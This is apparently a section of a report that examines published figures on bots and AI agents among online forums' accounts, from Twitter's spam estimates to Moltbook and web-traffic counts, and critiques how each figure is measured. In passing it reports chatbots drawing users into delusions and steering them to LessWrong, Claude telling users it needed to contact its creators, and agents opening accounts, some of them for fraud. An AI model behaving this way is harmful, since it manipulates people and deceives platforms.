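The labels used to score these tests are uncertain. All the communities came from *TwiBot-22* (2022), the collection that Hirwa and colleagues also used. Experts labelled only 1,000 of its million accounts. Hand-written rules and seven existing detectors labelled the rest, and the final labels matched the experts' 90.5% of the time. A method can score well partly by repeating the detectors' mistakes.

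Tan and colleagues also estimated that bots made up about 8% to 14% of the accounts that liked, shared or commented on two polls Elon Musk ran on Twitter after buying it. One asked whether to reinstate Donald Trump's account, and the other whether Musk should step down as chief executive. They argued that bots could have changed both results. But Twitter doesn't publish who voted, so the estimate doesn't cover the voters themselves. Even if bots cast the same share of votes, removing them could reverse only the closer poll, which ended 51.8% to 48.2%. The other ended 57.5% to 42.5%, so the winning side would still be narrowly ahead if it lost 14% of all votes.

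A forum could use the same method, but it would need to calibrate the models on its own new accounts. Tan and colleagues expect their method to mistake people for bots when accounts have short histories and few connections, as new accounts do.

### Musk, Twitter and "fewer than 5%"

In July 2022 Musk tried to withdraw from his agreement to buy Twitter, claiming among other things that the company had misled investors about its bots, and Twitter sued to enforce the deal. Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", meaning accounts that log in on a given day through its website, an app that can show adverts, or a paid product. Musk (2022), in *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff’s Verified Complaint*, said that the figure was at least 10%, but he and Twitter had measured different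 things.

| | Twitter | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts counted | Daily users, including those who only read | Accounts that publicly posted, shared or liked |
| Who judged them | Human reviewers with public and private data | Botometer |
| What they looked for | False or spam accounts | Accounts that appear automated |
| Result | Fewer than 5% | About a third |

Musk estimated that a third of visible accounts were bots. Since visible accounts made up about 30% of daily users, at least 10% of daily users would be bots even if every silent account belonged to a real person. Twitter replied that Musk's data included many accounts that weren't among its daily users and left out most of those that were. It also said that some of the bots Botometer looks for, such as accounts that report earthquakes, don't break Twitter's rules, and that Musk hadn't disclosed the score he used to identify a bot.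 Earlier that year, Botometer had rated Musk's own account as a likely bot, with a score of four out of five.

Musk's 10% is a minimum only if Botometer flagged accounts correctly. If it caught 90% of the spam accounts but also flagged 22% of the genuine ones, correcting for those errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula would lower the minimum to 5%. Neither side published Botometer's error rates on these accounts.

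Musk also made a weak objection that Twitter's reviewers looked at only 100 accounts a day, out of more than 200 million. Those samples add up to about 9,000 accounts a quarter, and if Twitter picked them at random, the margin of error on a 5% share is about half a percentage point. His objection to the reviewers' judgement was stronger, because if they missed half of the spam accounts, a measured 5% would mean a true 10%. Twitter said that more than one person reviewed each account, but that shows only whether the reviewers agreed. Twitter acknowledged in its filings to investors that the true number could be higher than its estimate.

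On 25 August, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, McCormick (2022), the judge, called Musk's data requests "absurdly broad" but ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts behind its estimate for the last quarter of 2021 and documents showing how it had chosen them. Musk's experts could then have labelled the same accounts and compared their results with Twitter's. Musk completed the purchase on 27 October, and no court ruled on the 5% estimate.

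Neither side's figure was a share of new accounts, but Twitter's claim that it removed more than a million spam accounts a day, during or soon after creation, is closer to one. If a million real people had also joined every day, or 365 million a year on a site with 238 million daily users, more than half of attempted sign-ups would have been spam. This could be true even if Twitter was right that spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users.

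## Published figures and what each one measures

The figures below come from forums, platforms and security companies, mostly from 2026. They count comments, rejected posts, banned accounts, votes or page requests, and none of them measures the share of AI agents among a forum's new accounts. Estimating a share of sign-ups from any of them requires guessing at least one missing number. Figures about bots can also describe different groups of accounts. For example, Twitter could remove a million spam accounts a day and still have few among its daily users.

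### Em-dashes on Hacker News

*New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (Marginalia, 2026) compares about 700 comments from Hacker News's page for newly registered accounts with about 700 from its page for all recent comments. Em-dashes (the long dash), arrows or similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the comments from new accounts (about 122) and 1.83% of those from the general page (about 13). The blogger made the comparison after getting the impression, in February 2026, that bots had overrun the site in the past few months. Some accounts were posting strings of random characters or a bare ten-digit number, and others were posting banal or slightly off-topic comments, which are harder to count.

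If both groups used the symbols equally often, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 7 × 10⁻²⁰ (the p-value in the post), so chance can't plausibly explain it. New accounts also mentioned AI or LLMs more often, in 18.67% of comments compared with 11.8%. That is weaker evidence of bots, because people who join Hacker News to talk about their AI product would produce the same difference.

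LLMs use a lot of em-dashes, so the most likely explanation is that they write many of the newcomers' comments. But people who don't run bot accounts also post em-dashes, such as a programmer who has ChatGPT tidy a comment in shaky English or someone whose phone converts two hyphens into an em-dash. Many bots write short replies that need no dash, and an operator can tell the model to leave dashes out.

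The 17.47% figure alone doesn't establish what share of newcomers' comments an LLM wrote. Even if human newcomers use these symbols as often as everyone else, in 1.83% of their comments, estimating that share with the Rogan–Gladen formula requires knowing how often LLM-written comments contain one of the symbols, which Marginalia didn't measure.

| LLM-written comments that contain a symbol | Newcomers' comments that an LLM wrote |
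|---|---|
| 100% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 86% |

Even a reliable figure from the right-hand column would measure the share of comments, not the share of new accounts. For example, if 20 accounts wrote 120 of the 122 comments with dashes, and 300 people wrote the other 580 comments, those 20 accounts would be only about 6% of the new accounts that commented. The figures also leave out newcomers who never comment, and probably those whose comments the site hides, as it hid those of Tenner, the agent that emailed Schneier.

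The comparison shows that newcomers' comments differ from other users' comments. An easy way to strengthen it would be to run the same count on newcomers' comments from 2021, before ChatGPT. If new accounts used ten times as many dashes then too, LLMs could not be the reason.

### Newcomers turned away by LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong is in a better position to publish a real share because its staff review each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. As *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes, the site also lists the posts and comments they reject, usually with an explanation, so outsiders can check the numbers.

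In mid-2025 Raemon, one of the moderators, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting nearly the same post. They presented themselves as case studies of an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to an LLM. A colleague's table showed a lower average of about eight a day in the previous month, up from less than one. Raemon found this hard to reconcile with the daily workload. About 30 users, and sometimes 60, were waiting for review each morning, and the moderators seemed to reject more than three-quarters of them for LLM-written "slop".

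The table left out that month's 80 comments. Adding them gives about 11 a day, roughly half of what Raemon's impression implies (three-quarters of 30, or more than 22). Raemon suspected that the moderators often put the task off because it was annoying, which let newcomers pile up, and that the impression mixed different kinds of user. A moderator who remembers the mornings with a backlog will overestimate the average. Estimates from forums that keep no records are probably too high for the same reason.

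Most of these newcomers also appear to have been people. Raemon described them as users whom a chatbot had drawn into a delusion, and guessed that chatbots were recommending LessWrong to them. Another member tested this by asking several chatbots, including Grok, Claude and ChatGPT, where to publish such ideas, and all of them listed LessWrong. Chatbots were therefore adding to the number of new accounts without registering any themselves. These users would all appear in a count of AI-written first posts, but none would appear in a count of bot accounts.

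Eight months after the first post, Raemon saw fewer of these users and more who had run machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT and admitted that they weren't experts. Their posts looked plausible at a glance, and the moderators sometimes disagreed about whether one was legitimate. Later, two new users in one week asked for help because Claude had told them that it needed to talk to its creators. An agent could have sent the same messages, and a moderator who saw only the text would have trouble telling the difference.

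In early 2026 another LessWrong moderator mentioned about a dozen obviously AI-written submissions a day. A critic of the site's policy counted 507 accepted posts in February, or 18 a day. If the moderators rejected nothing else, AI-written posts made up roughly 40% of submissions. The share among newcomers was probably higher, since many of the accepted posts must have come from established members. The share of bot accounts could still have been close to zero, because people could have submitted the AI-written posts themselves.

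LessWrong's rejection counts from before and after March 2026 are not comparable, because the site tightened its automatic filter that month. Rejections could have jumped without any increase in bots.

The EA Forum's moderators also review each new user's first contribution. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, most posts that aren't spam go on the front page, and a minority go to the author's personal blog, where fewer people see them. Moderators are more likely to move LLM-written posts there than human-written ones. They ban some users, mostly for clear spam, so a count of bans would miss a fluent agent that isn't advertising anything. Its posts would probably go to a personal blog instead.

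One daily reader of the forum, judging from the outside, complained of an onslaught of low-voted posts, mostly from brand-new users, and said the long ones were usually fully AI-generated. As an illustration, the reader went through the 14 posts from a single day and said most days looked much the same. Fourteen posts are too few for a reliable percentage. If seven had been AI-written, the true share over many similar days could be anything from about 23% to 77%. The reader also relied on Pangram's labels and on how the posts read, both of which assess only the text.

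The same reader suspected that bots were roaming the web and signing up to the forum by themselves. Another member thought chatbots might be recommending the forum to people, as had happened with LessWrong. The posts would look the same either way, but the forum's staff could test both explanations by checking each account's registration details, including its network address, its browser details and how long it took to fill in the form.

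### Digg's two months

Digg, a link-sharing site that once competed with Reddit, is the best-known forum to have blamed bots for its closure. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. TechSpot reported that the site's open beta started on 14 January 2026 and that the site shut down on 14 March.

Reuters reported on 13 March that Digg was laying off staff after failing to find product-market fit against established platforms. In a letter that 9to5Mac quoted at length, chief executive Justin Mezzell also described an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts, and promised that Digg would return.

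Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* gives the only figure, "tens of thousands" of banned accounts. Within hours of the launch, marketers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, which made accounts there valuable. Digg used its own tools and outside vendors against the accounts, but they weren't enough.

"Tens of thousands" is the number of accounts that got through sign-up and that Digg later caught, but the letter doesn't give the total number of new accounts. If Digg banned 50,000 accounts and kept 150,000, it banned a quarter of all new accounts. If it kept 950,000, it banned 5%. Either figure would leave out the bots Digg missed, which it says were many, and would include people who were paid to paste links by hand. The letter mentions "sophisticated AI agents" but does not explain how the staff distinguished an agent from a script.

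A company that is closing has some reason to blame bots, which are less embarrassing than a lack of interest. Digg admitted both, which makes its account more believable. Mezzell's complaint was also about trust in votes and comments, which a small share of bots can destroy. On a young site where 30 votes put a link on the front page, 30 bots among 3,000 members, or 1% of accounts, can choose the front page every day.

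### Reddit's daily totals

Reddit said in March 2026 that it removed an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to *Reddit Launches Human Verification to Combat Bot Crisis*. The article is a second-hand source, so Reddit's exact wording is uncertain. "Removed" could cover only existing accounts, or it could also include registrations that Reddit stopped.

Reddit's total of 100,000 removed accounts a day includes human spammers as well as bots, and it does not show what share of new sign-ups are bots. Suppose the total covers only existing accounts, and that 500,000 new accounts open on Reddit every day, a number invented for this example. If all the removed accounts were new, they were 20% of the day's sign-ups. If half of them were old accounts that had been bought or hijacked, the share falls to 10%. If all of them were new and Reddit missed one bot for each account it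 removed, the share rises to 40%.

The figures that Reddit published on 6 July 2026 measure what accounts do, and news outlets reported them in words that differ in meaning. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, wrote that Reddit's updated AI systems prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. TechCentral.ie wrote that they flag around 25,000 suspicious posts. A flagged post may not be spam, and it may stay up.

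The reports of 23 million spam views a day conflict more seriously. Global Dating Insights described them as views Reddit was recording, which would mean that people saw the spam. PPC Land, reporting the same number when Huffman gave it in June, described them as views Reddit's moderation models had prevented, which is more likely. Prevented views can only be an estimate, because nobody saw the posts. Dividing 23 million views by 25,000 posts gives 920 views per post, which seems high for spam, so the 23 million probably covers everything Reddit stops, and the 25,000 only what its newer systems catch.

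Reddit cancels nearly 2 million fake votes a day, a figure repeated in MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Those votes could come from about 400,000 accounts casting five votes a day each, or about 10,000 casting 200 each. Some of the accounts could belong to real people who sell their votes.

Reddit removed about 100,000 accounts a day in March and blocked about 25,000 posts and comments a day in July. Unless those rates changed greatly between March and July, most of the removed accounts can't have had a post or comment among the 25,000. Many may have done nothing yet, or only voted, since 2 million votes spread over 100,000 accounts would be 20 each. A researcher who looked only at posts would miss these accounts.

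The July figures also cover one kind of spam, the stealth marketing aimed at chatbots that Bloomberg described. They would include an employee who types a fake recommendation by hand, but not an agent that chats about gardening and sells nothing.

Outsiders would struggle to check these figures because Reddit now lets users hide their posting history, which has removed much of the public data that researchers could have used for an independent count. PPC Land reported in August 2025 that moderators had seen bot farms use the setting to avoid detection.

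### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents only, so in theory bots make up 100% of its new accounts. Its data is still useful for measuring how many accounts agents' owners open when registration is easy, and how many of those accounts ever become active.

Moltbook claimed more than 1.6 million agents by 4 February 2026, a few days after it opened. *AI or human?* (Desmarais) gave more than 2.6 million for 12 February. David Holtz of Columbia Business School estimated that only tens of thousands had posted in the site's early days (quoted in Dobuski, 2026, *An AI-only social network now has more than 1.6M 'users'*).

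| What the count covers | Agents |
|---|---|
| Registered in early February | 1.5 million |
| Posted or commented at least once | About 185,000 |
| Active enough for a study of their behaviour | 30,076 |
| Of those, active in two or more calendar weeks | 7,646 |

The first two numbers come from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which reported that about 12% of registered agents had posted or commented. The last two come from *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which used a larger Moltbook dataset that includes 181,946 agents. Most of them posted a handful of times and stopped. The study excluded agents with fewer than ten contributions, too few to tell whether a timer or a person was behind them, and agents that had registered too recently to judge.

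The two studies collected their data separately and found similar totals for agents that ever posted, so the true number is more likely to be near 180,000. Both totals are far below the claims on Moltbook's homepage. About 200 agents were registered in early February for every one that was active in two different weeks, so a forum that counted sign-ups would get a very different measure of its agent problem than one that counted lasting members.

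Wiz found about 17,000 owner accounts for these agents, with an average of 88 agents each. The number of people may have been smaller, since one person could have had several owner accounts. According to Desmarais, Moltbook set no limit on the number of agents per owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* adds that the site had no way to stop scripts from registering accounts in bulk.

The ratio of agents to operators would matter on a forum for humans. Suppose 10,000 people join in a month and 17 operators register 88 agents each. The 1,496 agents would make up 13% of new accounts, but the operators would be less than 0.2% of the people involved. A moderator could remove all the agents by finding and banning those 17 operators. However, 88 is an average, and a few operators with thousands of agents may account for much of it.

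By the end of the period that *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* covers, the rush had slowed to a few tens of newly active agents a day, while the site still received about 10,000 new posts a day. Agents' share of posts would therefore have been high even though few agents were newly active.

The 100% figure is not quite right either, because people posted on Moltbook while pretending to be agents. Desmarais described Peter Girnus, a product manager who said he had posed as Agent #847,291 and written one of the site's most viral posts, a manifesto announcing the end of the human age. Li's timing study, despite its problems, also suggests that people steered many of the accounts.

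### Bots' share of web traffic

Headlines that bots now outnumber people online are based on counts of web traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites two of these counts. Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. Thales, the French group that includes the security company Imperva, attributed 53% of traffic to bots in its 2026 *Bad Bot Report*. The 53% probably describes 2025, since *Clear Human Web* (2026) dates the report to April 2026.

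The two percentages are close, but Thales says bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2023, while Cloudflare says this happened in June 2026. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic because no company can observe the whole web. Each company measures its own customers' sites. Cloudflare's result surprised its chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had predicted in March that bots would not make up more than half of traffic until the end of 2027.

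Detection errors also affect traffic figures. Agents that browse like people often go undetected, as Osmonbekov noted, which makes the measured bot share too low. Filters can also mistake real visitors for bots. If a filter caught every bot but misclassified 10% of human requests, a true bot share of 48% would be measured as 53%, wrongly putting bots in the majority.

A bigger problem for forums is that bots' share of requests can differ greatly from their share of new accounts. A forum might have 1,000 human visitors in a day, each of whom opens 20 pages, and one crawler that copies 22,600 old threads to train an LLM. The crawler would make 53% of the requests without registering an account. On another day, with the same human traffic and no crawler, 50 of the visitors might open accounts while 100 agents each open one, using three requests to fill in the sign-up form. The agents would then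 make only 1.5% of the requests but open two-thirds of the new accounts.

Edwards (2026), in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, reported that traffic from AI agents that act on websites grew by 7,851% in a year, or nearly 80-fold. The report was for HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites from fraud. Even after that growth, agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a summary of the same research. The rest came from programs that collect pages for training or for immediate use in answers.

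Even if AI systems had produced all of the bot traffic in Cloudflare's count, agents would have made only about 1% of web requests (1.7% of 57.5%). This is a rough ceiling for the end of 2025, because it combines two companies' data from different months, and agent traffic has probably grown since. An 80-fold rise can happen quickly when traffic starts near zero and a few companies launch new products.

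HUMAN's sample is also of little use for measuring agent activity on forums. It covers around 1,200 customers, and more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic on their sites went to retail, streaming and media, or travel. Product and search pages accounted for 77% of the agents' activity. The data therefore mostly reflects activity such as comparing prices, rather than applying to join a Mastodon server.

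HUMAN's research includes one figure on accounts that agents open. It covers attacks that take place after login, which usually involve stolen accounts. The number of these attacks in which an agent had created the account rose by 89% in a year. This is good evidence that agents now register accounts and that some of them do so for fraud. But neither summary gives the number of attacks behind the percentage, so the increase could be small or large in absolute terms. The figure also leaves out every agent that registered and did nothing suspicious.

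HUMAN, Thales and Cloudflare all sell tools for detecting or controlling bots, so large numbers help their business. Edwards ends his summary by advertising HUMAN's product for managing agents. This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and all three companies agree that automated traffic is growing. But it may explain why the 7,851% growth figure reaches headlines more easily than the 1.7% share.

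### The figures side by side

The table lists each figure, the stage at which it was counted, and the main reason it can't be used as a share of new sign-ups.

| Figure | Stage counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News: symbols in 17.47% of new accounts' comments | Visible comments | People use the symbols too, and many bots don't |
| LessWrong: about 8 new users a day with chatbot "discoveries", mid-2025 | First posts under review | Most were probably people |
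| EA Forum: one reader's look at 14 posts | Published posts | Tiny sample, and a test of text only |
| Digg: "tens of thousands" of banned accounts | Accounts caught after sign-up | No total number of accounts |
| Reddit: 100,000 accounts removed a day | Accounts of unknown age | Second-hand, with no count of new accounts |
| Reddit: about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day | Posts and comments | Covers marketing by people as well as bots |
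| Reddit: nearly 2 million fake votes a day | Votes | Unknown number of votes per account |
| Moltbook: 1.5 million agents, about 17,000 owners | Registered accounts | A site for agents only, where most never posted |
| Cloudflare: 57.5%, and Thales: 53% | Web requests | Most bots that request pages never register |
| HUMAN Security: 7,851% growth in agent traffic | Web requests | Very small base, mostly on shopping, media and travel sites |
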